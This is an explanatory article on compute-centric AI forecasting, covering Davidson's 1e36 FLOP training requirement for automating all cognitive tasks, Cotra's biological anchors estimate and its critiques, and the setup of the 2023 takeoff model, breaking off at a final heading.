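# The effective training compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks in compute-centric AI forecasts

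## What the training requirement measures

Compute-centric forecasting predicts progress in artificial intelligence from the amount of computation, or compute, that developers use to train AI systems. A forecaster estimates how much compute would be enough to train AI with a specified ability, projects how fast developers will scale up their training runs, and finds the year in which the projected runs reach the estimate. The approach is based on the observation that larger models trained on more data have tended to be more capable, and that increasing either model size or data takes more compute.

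In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2023) estimated that training AI able to do every cognitive task would take about 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He wanted to forecast how long AI would take to go from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. When he varied his model's inputs one at a time, the training requirement affected the answer more than any other input.

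A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is an amount of work, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine does it. Forecasters write FLOP totals in powers of ten (1e36 is a 1 followed by 36 zeros) and compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so four OOMs is a factor of 10,000. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* puts the largest training run as of July 2022 at about 3e24 FLOP. The estimate of 1e36 is more than 11 OOMs larger, a factor of roughly 300 billion.

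### AI that can do every cognitive task

The forecast is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A single general system or a collection of narrow systems working together could meet this definition, though he thinks the collection fits his model better.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes much of the work in manual trades. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, a plumber does cognitive work when looking at and listening to a leak, choosing a plan and deciding on each movement. Only the purely physical part of the job is excluded.

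"Readily" adds two conditions. It must be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that the AI can perform the task in practice, and they must be able to finish those changes within a year if they prioritise them. An AI that could draft a firm's contracts well, but only after the firm had spent three years rebuilding its records, would not meet the second condition.

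The percentage is a share of pay. Davidson weights each task by the money people earned while performing it in 2020, as a fraction of everything people earned:

weight of task T = (total earnings from time spent on T) / (total earnings from all tasks)

In an economy of two workers, suppose one earns $50 an hour and spends 1,000 hours a year on bookkeeping and 1,000 on phone calls, while the other earns $25 an hour and spends 2,000 hours a year on phone calls. Bookkeeping takes up a quarter of the hours, but weighted by pay it is a third of the work, because it accounts for $50,000 of the $150,000 in wages. World output is around $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so Davidson estimates, using the same weighting, that AI that automated 20% of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year, and that automating 1% would add about $500 billion.

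Davidson concedes that his definition has several weaknesses. Nobody has a good way to measure what share of tasks AI can perform. The economy also keeps producing new tasks that a list from 2020 leaves out, and AI will create some of them. The definition also doesn't include a price, which Davidson left out because compute was already cheap. He assumes the human brain does the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP/s, a common median estimate, and renting that much compute cost about $10 an hour in 2022.

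### Effective compute

Training runs from different years are hard to compare, because algorithms improve. A developer in 2025 may get the same result from a tenth of the FLOP that a developer in 2020 would have needed. Davidson handles this by counting better algorithms as if they were extra FLOP. The total, which he calls effective compute, is a product of three terms:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

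The last two terms together give physical compute, the operations that the chips carry out. Software is a multiplier that equals 1 in the reference year and doubles each time algorithms become twice as efficient in their use of physical FLOP. A training run that uses 1e35 physical FLOP and algorithms ten times as efficient as those of the reference year therefore counts as 1e36 effective FLOP. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, another compute-based forecast, makes the same distinction between physical and effective FLOP.

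The multiplier matters so much because even a very large budget buys far too little physical compute at the prices forecasters use. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses a rental price of $1 an hour for a chip that delivers about 1e14 FLOP/s, which comes to 3.6e17 FLOP per dollar. Davidson expects spending on the largest run to level off at around 1% of world output, or roughly $1 trillion. That would buy 3.6e29 physical FLOP, which falls short of 1e36 by a factor of nearly three million. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would together have to make up the difference.

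Since the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. In a worked example in the same report, spending grows at 30% a year and hardware and software at 40% each, all as continuous rates. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year, so it triples every year and takes about 13 years to rise from 1e30 to 1e36.

### The claim behind the number

According to Davidson, a training requirement of 1e36 FLOP means that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI using the ideas they already had, if they had received that much compute and about two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes the same scenario as one in which algorithms stay at their 2020 level while people make a concerted effort over several years.

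The experts in this scenario scale up and refine the methods of the time, without needing to invent a new approach to AI. Later discoveries only reduce the compute required. Forecasters can record such a discovery in two equivalent ways. They can hold the requirement at 1e36 FLOP and count each training run as using more effective compute, or they can leave the runs alone and lower the physical FLOP that AGI requires, so that algorithms ten times as good reduce it to 1e35. Whether algorithmic progress behaves like a multiplier on compute is disputed.

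In effect, the scenario also assumes that the experts have enough good training material, since Davidson's model has no separate input for data or training environments. It further assumes that some finite amount of compute would have been enough. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, from which Davidson took the idea of a training requirement, is more cautious. Its probability distribution allows for the possibility that no amount would have been enough, as Davidson explains in a forum post, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

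### Training the system and running it

The training requirement covers only the compute used to train the system. Forecasters separately count the compute needed to run it, which they call runtime compute. Davidson's best guess for runtime compute is 1e16 FLOP/s per AGI with 2020 algorithms, ten times his figure for the brain.

Training an AGI takes far more compute than running one for a year. A human work year of 250 eight-hour days is 7.2 million seconds, so one AGI working those hours at 1e16 FLOP/s would use about 7e22 FLOP. Training at 1e36 FLOP takes about 13 orders of magnitude more. A reply to the LessWrong post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives the same ratio for the model's default settings.

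Anyone with enough hardware to train AGI could therefore run an enormous number of copies. If the training run lasts 1e7 seconds, a little under four months, the hardware must deliver 1e29 FLOP/s, enough to run 1e13 AGIs at once. Davidson gets a similar result, about 10 trillion, from his own assumptions.

This matters for the definition because Davidson distinguishes performing a task from automating it. In a note to the version on Open Philanthropy's site, he explains that AI counts as AGI if there is enough compute to run one copy. Automating a task takes enough copies to replace everyone who does it. With trillions of copies available, AGI and full automation arrive at almost the same time, and Davidson finds that runtime compute rarely limits automation. A much lower training requirement would widen the gap between them. If 1e28 FLOP were enough, and each copy still needed 1e16 FLOP/s,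 the same four-month calculation would yield only 100,000 copies, too few to take over the world's cognitive work. Abundant runtime compute may also make up for a smaller training run, which is a reason to expect full automation at somewhat less than the stated requirement.

### From effective compute to a share of tasks

In Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, the training requirement is the top point of a curve that relates the effective compute of the largest training run so far to the percentage of cognitive tasks AI can perform. In his best-guess scenario, 1e36 effective FLOP corresponds to 100% of tasks and 1e32 to 20%. He calls the distance between these points, here four OOMs, the effective FLOP gap, and he interpolates the values in between. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later revision of the model, gives his central estimate of the distance from 1% to 20% as another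 two OOMs, which puts the 1% point at about 1e30.

At each step, the simulation multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run, then uses the curve to find the share of tasks automated. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains how this share feeds into three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Their output determines the economy's capital, compute, and hardware and software efficiency at the next step. More automation speeds up research, which enlarges the next training run, which automates more tasks. Research tasks take slightly less effective compute to automate than tasks in the general economy, so AI starts to speed up its own development before it has automated an equal share of tasks elsewhere.

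Davidson chooses the compute requirement for automating 100% of cognitive tasks, then subtracts the gap to find where the curve starts. A lower requirement therefore lowers the compute at which AI first becomes economically important, unless the gap changes too. When he sampled the requirement from a distribution based on the biological anchors report, with a median of about 1e36, the median year for full automation was 2043. With a median of 1e31, it was 2034. Both projections date from 2023 and are included here only to show how much the forecast depends on the requirement.

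Later modellers have kept the general design. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also links compute to an expanding set of tasks, and presents this as the AI community's standard way of thinking about automation.

### 2020 algorithms or 2022 algorithms

The size of an effective FLOP depends on the reference year, and the sources for this model use two different years. Davidson defines the 1e36 requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI, which coded the simulation, gives the same input in "2022 FLOP" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Both use the figure 1e36, though a 2022 FLOP is worth more than a 2020 FLOP. Davidson's report also weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, while his forum post uses 2022.

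How much this matters depends on how fast algorithms improved in those two years. In his forecasts, Davidson assumes that the efficiency of software for training AGI doubles every 2.5 years, which he calls conservative. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* uses a much faster rate of about 3x a year, based on Epoch AI's trend data. A rate of 6x a year can serve as a high case.

| Software progress | Gain over two years | Gain in OOMs | 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, in 2022 FLOP |
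| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 1.7x | 0.2 | 5.7e35 |
| 3x a year | 9x | 1.0 | 1.1e35 |
| 6x a year | 36x | 1.6 | 2.8e34 |

These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the requirement itself. Davidson compares scenarios at 1e33, 1e36 and 1e39 FLOP, a range of six OOMs, and the aggressive median of 1e31 is five OOMs below his own. The choice of label shifts the figure by about a quarter of that six-OOM range even at 6x a year, and by a twenty-fifth at Davidson's own rate.

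2020 is better supported than 2022 as the reference year for algorithms. Davidson derived the figure from the biological anchors report, which estimates how much compute training AGI would have taken with 2020 algorithms, and nothing in his derivation adjusts it to 2022. The reference year is only approximate, though, because he also gives his hypothetical experts two to five years to experiment, which is at least as long as the gap between the two dates.

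The label causes larger errors when someone compares a real training run with the requirement. If software progress is 3x a year, a 2024 run gets a software multiplier of 81 when the count starts in 2020, but only 9 when it starts in 2022. A forecaster who takes the multiplier from one start year and the requirement from the other will misjudge the remaining gap by a factor of nine.

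## The biological anchors estimate

Nobody has yet trained an AI that can do every cognitive task, so forecasters can't directly measure the compute it takes. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore started from humans, the only existing example of general intelligence. She took biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain or over a human lifetime, and used each to estimate how much compute it would take to train a comparable AI with 2020 algorithms. She then weighted the estimates by how plausible she found them.

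Cotra forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would raise economic growth from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%. She pictures either a system that could replace workers across a wide range of jobs or an automated scientist that could develop other powerful technologies within a few years. This is a lower bar than AGI, because neither system would have to do every cognitive task. Davidson acknowledges the difference in the version of his report on Open Philanthropy's site, but thinks the same framework can forecast AGI.

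Cotra circulated her report as a draft in July 2020 and asked readers not to share its main graphs widely, because she expected to revise it. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who summarised it for the Alignment Newsletter, also warned that the numbers might change.

### From a brain to a neural network

A human brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections through which brain cells signal each other. Each synapse transmits about 0.1 to 2 signals per second, so the brain handles about 1e13 to 2e15 signals per second. To convert this into FLOP/s, Cotra has to guess how many operations a computer would need to reproduce the useful effect of one signal. Her median for the whole brain is 1e15 FLOP/s, which Davidson also uses, within a range of about 1e13 to 1e16.

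She then considers how much less efficient than a brain an AI built with 2020 methods would be. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times more energy. But a transformative AI could do without many of the abilities that helped our ancestors survive. Cotra settles on a factor of ten, so her model needs about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of thinking or experience a person has in one second, however fast the AI runs. People read about four words per second, so a language model that processes 4,000 words has had about 1,000 subjective seconds of experience.

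The next step is to estimate the size of the model. A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a network with more parameters generally needs more data. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per input. Cotra thinks a model working at human speed would process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second, since people speak, read and react at a few steps per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP per second would have 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Cotra centres her distribution on 3e14, about the number of synapses in a human brain.

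### From a neural network to a training run

Cotra calculates the training compute with one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the compute per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and H is the horizon length, the subjective time that the model must spend to produce one data point. K and α determine how many data points a model of size P needs. If α were 1, a model twice as large would need twice as much data. Published measurements on neural networks had given values between 0.37 and 1.39, and Cotra chose a median of 0.8. In one of her worked examples K is 1,700. With 3e14 parameters, these values give

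1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14 data points,

or about two for each parameter.

A language model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback on every word, so its horizon length is well under a second. A model that plays a game and gets feedback only at the end, when it wins or loses, may need a whole game to produce one data point. Inserting a blank frame between every two frames of a video game would make the model process twice as many frames for the same feedback, so training should take about twice as much compute.

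Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

She thinks short horizons would be enough for more than 5% of the work people do for pay. A customer service model, for example, could learn from transcripts of calls that last a few minutes and often choose its next reply without looking ahead to the end of the call.

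The argument for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing AI, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals train for a few years. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 read the equivalent of 3,000 years of text. Cotra argues that a transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and she doubts that researchers could write a training algorithm that efficient. Instead, they would have to train a model that develops its own efficient way of learning, which is called meta-learning. Our ancestors acquired this ability through natural selection, which takes about a generation to favor one animal's way of learning over another's. If AI developers have to wait as long for feedback, each data point will take months or years of subjective time.

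Cotra uses the same formula to explain why no AI in 2020 could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and about 3e9 parameters, which would make the model smaller than a mouse's brain. Training it would take about 2e25 FLOP and cost $200 million, which is a lot to pay for a system that learns video games. (Her printed formula has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but the result matches 3e9.)

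Developers may be able to shorten the horizon. They could have people rate each action when the model takes it, without waiting for the long-term results. They could train a model on short steps of reasoning and have it chain many steps together. Skills from short problems might also carry over to long ones, since a model that had learned the rules of arithmetic could add numbers of any length. Some jobs already consist of short episodes, such as an investor spending a few days evaluating a company.

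Real training would probably mix short and long data points, so their average length is what matters. If 1% of the data points had to last a year and the rest took seconds, the average would still be more than three days. Cotra also considers a case in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

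### A worked example

Cotra divides the possible horizons into three ranges, each spanning a factor of 1,000. Short horizons run from 1 second to 1,000 seconds, with a median of 32 seconds. Medium horizons run up to a million seconds, or about 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours. Long horizons run up to a billion seconds, or 32 years, with a median of about one year.

Using the medium-horizon median of 8.8 hours, or 3.2e4 seconds, the calculation is

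1e16 FLOP per second × 3.2e4 seconds per data point × 6.5e14 data points ≈ 2e35 FLOP.

Cotra's median for medium horizons is 3e34, about seven times lower. She multiplies probability distributions, while this example multiplies their central values, and the two methods can give different answers when the distributions are skewed.

The next table keeps the model and the number of data points the same and changes only the horizon.

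| Horizon length | Subjective seconds | Training FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 10 | 6.5e31 |
| 1 hour | 3.6e3 | 2.3e34 |
| 1 day | 8.6e4 | 5.6e35 |
| 30 days | 2.6e6 | 1.7e37 |

Going from ten seconds to a month multiplies the requirement by about 260,000, or 5.4 orders of magnitude. Two forecasters who agree on brain size, model size and the amount of data the model needs could still differ by that much.

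### The genome, the human lifetime and evolution

Cotra studied three more hypotheses less closely. In the first, she keeps the formula and the 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, but replaces the brain-sized parameter count with the size of the human genome, about 7.5e8 bytes. She reasons that evolution searched for small genomes that produce large brains, and AI researchers might be able to search in a similarly compact way. She assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years, since the model would still have to acquire an ability that evolution took generations to select for. Her median is 3e33 FLOP. As a check, a five-year horizon and one data point per parameter give about 1.2e33 FLOP.

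She doubts that researchers could quickly build such a compact model, which would have to perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. She finds the genome more useful as a guess at how many long-horizon data points an ordinary network might need, but has doubts about that too. Mice and humans have genomes of nearly the same size. If the genome determined the amount of data, someone could have trained the video game learner for a few million dollars, but nobody had managed it despite various attempts.

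The second hypothesis is that training takes about as much compute as a brain uses while a child grows into a productive adult. Cotra allows 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years, which at 1e15 FLOP/s comes to 1e24 FLOP. She then raises this by three OOMs, to 1e27. One reason is that existing AI systems needed much more experience than people do. GPT-3 had read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played for about 10,000 lifetimes. Another is that babies are born with useful instincts that an AI might have to learn.

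The third starts from all the computation in animal brains since neurons first appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. Tiny animals account for a large share of the total, so Cotra treats the average ancestor as something like a nematode, a small worm whose nervous system performs about 1e4 FLOP/s, and assumes a population of 1e21. Together these animals perform 1e25 FLOP/s, or 1e41 FLOP over 1e16 seconds.

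Cotra thinks developers could improve on evolution, for example with smaller populations and cleaner tests of which individuals perform best. She still leaves the median at 1e41, partly because the calculation may leave out part of the evolutionary process, such as what happened before true neurons existed.

### The weights and the combined median

Some of these hypotheses imply that a training run affordable in 2020 might already have been enough. No such run had produced anything close to transformative AI, and Cotra treats this as evidence against low compute requirements. AlphaStar, which she identifies as the most compute-intensive training run of 2019, used about 1e23 FLOP and cost only around $1 million. Companies would have spent much more if they had expected large profits. She therefore rules out requirements below 1e23 FLOP, keeps the original probability of those above 1e27, and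 gradually reduces the probability of those in between, cutting it by half at 1e25.

This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution and moves its median from 1e27 to 1e28. The short-horizon distribution loses about 10%, and the others lose less than 5%. Cotra counts the loss against each hypothesis when she sets its weight.

| Hypothesis | How Cotra gets the training FLOP | Median | Weight |
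| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds × 1,000 | 1e28 after the update | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | F × H × data points, with H around 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | F × H × data points, with 7.5e8 parameters and H around 5 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | F × H × data points, with H around 8.8 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | F × H × data points, with H around 1 year | 1e38 | 15% |
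| Evolution | 1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than evolution | No estimate | None | 10% |

The weights are judgments, and Cotra expects other people to choose different ones. She started from the long-horizon neural network anchor as a default that errs on the high side, because it takes no shortcuts with the data or the horizon. She gives about an 80% chance that this approach, or one needing less compute, would work with 2020 algorithms, though she can see how someone might put the chance at one third.

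The last 10% is the probability that even evolution's compute would not be enough. Cotra thinks a case could be made for 25%, but not for 50%. Her main argument for a low probability is that AI had already matched some evolved abilities with a tiny fraction of evolution's compute. AlphaStar's training run used less compute than animal brains used in one second of evolutionary history. When she turns the requirement into dates, she assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if the requirement exceeds the evolution estimate.

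Cotra presents the combined distribution as a chart, but the weights are enough for a rough estimate of its median. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses, which require the least compute, have a combined weight of 35%, and the medium-horizon hypothesis brings the total to 65%. The 50% mark therefore falls in the middle of the medium-horizon hypothesis, which has a median of 3e34. The distributions are wide and overlap, which probably raises the combined median a little, to around 1e35. Davidson's 1e36 comes from a modified version of this distribution.

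The extreme hypotheses mainly determine the width of the distribution and have little effect on its centre. In his retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander notes that the estimates barely change if one keeps only the medium-horizon neural network hypothesis.

That width depends on how one combines the hypotheses' distributions. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticised its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. Cotra averages the distributions, as if one hypothesis were true and she didn't know which. A comment on the same post points to a Bayesian alternative, which treats the hypotheses as separate noisy measurements of one number and gives the more precise ones more weight. Suppose two estimates are centred on 1e31 and 1e38, each with a standard deviation of three OOMs.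 Both methods give a centre of about 3e34, but the standard deviation is 4.6 OOMs with Cotra's method and 2.1 with the alternative.

Cotra's wider spread is easier to defend because the genome hypothesis and all three neural network hypotheses use the same estimate of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. They are therefore not independent, and an error in that estimate would push all four in the same direction.

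### Is the brain the right place to start?

The best-known attack on the whole method is *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI. It places Cotra's report in a series of failed forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Around 2006 someone else calculated that evolution had used about 1e43 operations to produce the human brain. Each forecaster thought the previous one had picked the wrong biological quantity, but Yudkowsky thinks the mistake was basing the forecasts on biology at all.

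Yudkowsky's main argument is that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, and he thinks comparing operations is no better justified. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times per second, so a brain has to do an enormous amount in parallel. Chips perform billions of steps per second one after another, and Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled designer could use this to build a mind that needs fewer operations than a brain, though he allows that the first AGI could need more.

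This objection works better against Moravec than against Cotra. Moravec derived a date directly from the brain's computing speed. Cotra's neural network hypotheses use biology to estimate the compute per subjective second, and from that the size of the model, but they take the amount of data from experiments on real networks. The lifetime and evolution hypotheses, which together have 15% of the weight, are much more vulnerable to the objection because they assume that training an AI will take about as much compute as a natural process did.

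Yudkowsky also argues that the compute needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building it, which nobody can measure. Because knowledge mostly accumulates, later methods will probably need less compute than the best ones known today, so an estimate based on today's methods will be too high. Cotra allows for better algorithms by assuming that the compute needed halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that this assumption would have failed in the past. It implies an improvement of about 50x from 2006 to 2021, so researchers should have been able to match any AI of 2021 using 2006 methods and 50 times the compute. He finds that absurd, because the methods that made deep neural networks practical were only just appearing in 2006.

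The argument is a serious problem for forecasts of arrival dates, which depend on how fast algorithms improve. It is less of a problem for the estimated training requirement, which covers only 2020 algorithms, as long as forecasters can treat later discoveries as a multiplier on compute.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends the method in a more modest form in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific weaknesses that critics point out, but thinks the estimates are still useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. In his view, the argument only requires that training a brain-sized network on months-long tasks would probably work, not that developers will do it, because they will use a cheaper method if they find one.

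This is a reasonable defence of Cotra's report, but it doesn't help with uses that need a single central estimate, such as Davidson's model. If the neural network estimates are closer to upper limits than to best guesses, the middle of the distribution is too high to be that estimate.

Events since 2020 have favoured Cotra's general approach. Astral Codex Ten concludes that no new paradigm has overturned it as of 2026, that AI has improved mainly through more compute, and that her dates were too late mostly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late, though not because of a paradigm shift. This does not confirm her estimate of the compute required, which could be off by several OOMs even if she was right about what drives progress.

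### Synapses and parameters

Even if the brain is a sensible starting point, its compute is hard to measure. Yudkowsky thinks it quite possible that slow chemical changes inside neurons matter more than is usually assumed, which would raise the estimate. Moravec's estimate is much lower than Cotra's. He based it on the retina, the part of the brain scientists understand best, and his character in the dialogue remarks that the retina does not seem to perform one operation for every signal at every synapse.

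An error in the brain compute figure has a large effect because the figure enters the calculation twice. A model that runs on more compute is also assumed to have more parameters, and therefore to need more data. With α at 0.8, raising the compute per subjective second by one OOM raises the training requirement by 1.8 OOMs. If Moravec's 1e13 is right rather than Cotra's 1e15, the medium-horizon median falls by 3.6 OOMs, from 3e34 to about 8e30.

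The step from running compute to parameters is also uncertain. Some networks use only a small part of their parameters for each input, and Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did a lot of computation with relatively few learned values. Cotra argues that networks of the same design tend to keep a similar ratio of compute to parameters as they grow, and that the largest networks of 2020 are the best available guide to this ratio.

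She also tests the comparison against animals. By her estimate, AI models in 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she sees nothing in the evidence that obviously contradicts this. The test is weak because there is no common scale for comparing a bee with a program that plays StarCraft.

### Can anyone measure the horizon length?

Horizon length has more influence on the neural network estimates than any other input, and it may be the hardest to measure. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a forum post, concludes that using it to predict training compute is "quite hard", though it may still offer qualitative insight. A researcher could estimate the horizon by training many models on the task and measuring how much data they need, but that is expensive and works only for training methods that already exist. Cotra instead reasons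 about how long the feedback takes.

That reasoning may overstate the compute required, because Cotra's formula assumes that compute rises in proportion to the horizon. In a toy experiment on images of handwritten digits, researchers found that the data requirement had two parts, one that grew with the horizon and one that depended only on the task. A tenfold longer horizon would therefore require less than ten times as much data. The experiment left out one difficulty of real long tasks, that useful feedback may be rare, so it doesn't show how a large model would behave.

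Developers could also do most of the training at short horizons. A model might learn nearly everything by predicting text and then need only a little practice on long tasks. Several researchers told Cotra they found this plausible, which is one reason she gives short horizons 20%. Shah, in his review for the Alignment Newsletter, put 30% on short horizons, 40% on medium and 10% on long, and dropped the genome hypothesis. He pointed out that even if a scientist produces only one data point a year, that data point takes about 7e6 seconds of work at 40 hours a week, which is near the bottom of Cotra's long-horizon range.

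Astral Codex Ten concludes the opposite, that short horizons are ruled out. Its evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. AI systems have moved well past tasks that take people seconds and can now do many that take hours, but they are still not AGI.

However, METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks that a finished model can do, while Cotra's is the amount of thinking behind each data point in training. A model could learn mostly from next-word prediction, at less than a second of thinking per data point, and still complete a task that takes a person several hours. To the extent that current models learned this way, their success on long tasks is evidence for short training horizons, and therefore for a lower compute requirement. Developers now also train models directly on longer tasks, so it is hard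 to tell how much of the ability came from each kind of training.

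## How the 2023 model set 1e36 and the spread around it

Cotra's distribution for transformative AI has a median of roughly 1e35 FLOP. AGI is a harder target, so Davidson moved the whole distribution up by one order of magnitude. He also cut the probability that training would need more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%. These two changes give a median of about 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

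The 1e36 figure is not based on new evidence about brains or neural networks. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's simulation and Epoch AI's GATE both use the biological anchors method to set the requirement. Because they share a method, their agreement is weak support for the number.

### Are the two changes justified?

Davidson explains the changes briefly in footnotes. He adds the extra OOM because full automation is a higher bar than transformative AI. This explains why he raised the estimate, but he doesn't say why he raised it by one OOM rather than half an OOM or three.

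Davidson's own model allows a rough check of the added OOM. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at 1e32 effective FLOP and all of them at 1e36. If the share rises evenly with each OOM, it reaches 80% at 1e35, so adding one OOM assumes that transformative AI can do about 80% of cognitive tasks. Davidson estimates that automating a share x of tasks multiplies economic output by between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)³, depending on how many AIs work on the automated tasks. Automating 80% of tasks would then increase output at least fivefold. An economy growing at 30% a year, Cotra's mark of transformative AI, takes about six years to grow that much, so 80% is plausible.

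A lower level of automation is also plausible for transformative AI, because Cotra would also count an automated scientist as transformative, and such a system might need to do only half of all cognitive tasks. On the same curve, AGI would then take 2.5 OOMs more compute than transformative AI, and the median requirement would be around 3e37. One OOM is a reasonable guess for this gap, but an error of about an OOM in either direction would not be surprising.

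The cut from 10% to 4% in the probability that evolution's compute would be too little is harder to defend. Davidson gives no reason for it, and a harder target should, if anything, raise that probability. Cotra thought one could argue for 25%. One possible justification for the cut is that moving the distribution up by an OOM also moves the median of the evolution hypothesis from 1e41 to 1e42, so the distribution already includes some of the cases Cotra had counted as needing more than evolution's compute. Davidson doesn't make this argument, though, and it doesn't lead to 4% in particular.

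The two changes also move the median in opposite directions. Cotra's published weights allow a rough estimate of the effect, assuming that each of her six hypotheses has a bell-shaped distribution in OOMs around its median, with a standard deviation of two or three OOMs, and that the six percentage points Davidson removed go to the hypotheses in proportion to their weights. The cut then lowers the median by 0.3 to 0.4 OOMs. Adding one OOM brings the median to between 3e35 and 5e35, close to Davidson's "~1e36" given how roughly everyone rounds these numbers.

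The cut probably matters more for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. It lowers that chance by six percentage points if Davidson's simulation, like Cotra's forecast, rules out arrival before 2100 whenever training takes more compute than evolution used.

### The best-guess run and the Monte Carlo

For his best-guess run, Davidson sets the requirement to 1e36 and every other input to its best-guess value. The simulation produces a single future, in which AI can automate all cognitive tasks in 2044 and takeoff (the time from 20% to 100% automation) lasts about five years.

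The second use is a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs to show how uncertainty about the inputs affects the results. Epoch AI ran Davidson's simulation 10,000 times. The values drawn for the requirement have a median of 1e36, and many runs use a value several OOMs away from it.

Davidson draws the requirement differently from the other inputs. For each of the others he chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, where "aggressive" means that it makes takeoff faster. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. As he explains in a footnote on Open Philanthropy's site, the requirement is the only exception, because he draws it from the modified version of Cotra's distribution. It can therefore take extreme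 values, while the other inputs stay within the range he chose. (The instructions for the public code, Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, differ on this last point. They treat the three values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which would put one draw in ten outside the range.)

Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, the middle 80% of Davidson's distribution for the requirement runs from about 1e30 to somewhere between 1e42 and 1e43, a range of 12 or 13 OOMs. The exact ends depend on the width assumed for each hypothesis, but any reasonable width would give a wide range, since Cotra's lowest and highest medians are 13 OOMs apart.

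The draws are correlated. Davidson assumes a medium correlation between the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap, since the more compute AGI takes to train, the more likely it is that AI could do 20% of tasks with far less. For example, short-horizon training might be enough for 20% of tasks, while the rest need long-horizon training. He also assumes a medium correlation between the requirement and the growth of investment, because if the requirement is low, developers will start from a lower level of spending, which is easier to raise quickly. Davidson thinks he probably made the correlations between inputs too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme outcomes.

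The median date in the Monte Carlo runs, 2043, is close to the best-guess run's 2044, but the median takeoff is much shorter, at 2.9 years compared with about five. Davidson attributes part of the difference to the gap, which has a median of 3.3 OOMs in the Monte Carlo runs and is 4 OOMs in the best-guess run. The smaller gap shortens takeoff to about four years. The rest comes from runs in which AI research is much easier to automate than other work. The Monte Carlo takeoff may also be shorter because he counts only runs that reach full automation before 2100. This excludes at least a tenth of the runs, which tend to have high requirements and, because the two are correlated, wide gaps.

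### Why a low requirement limits the gap

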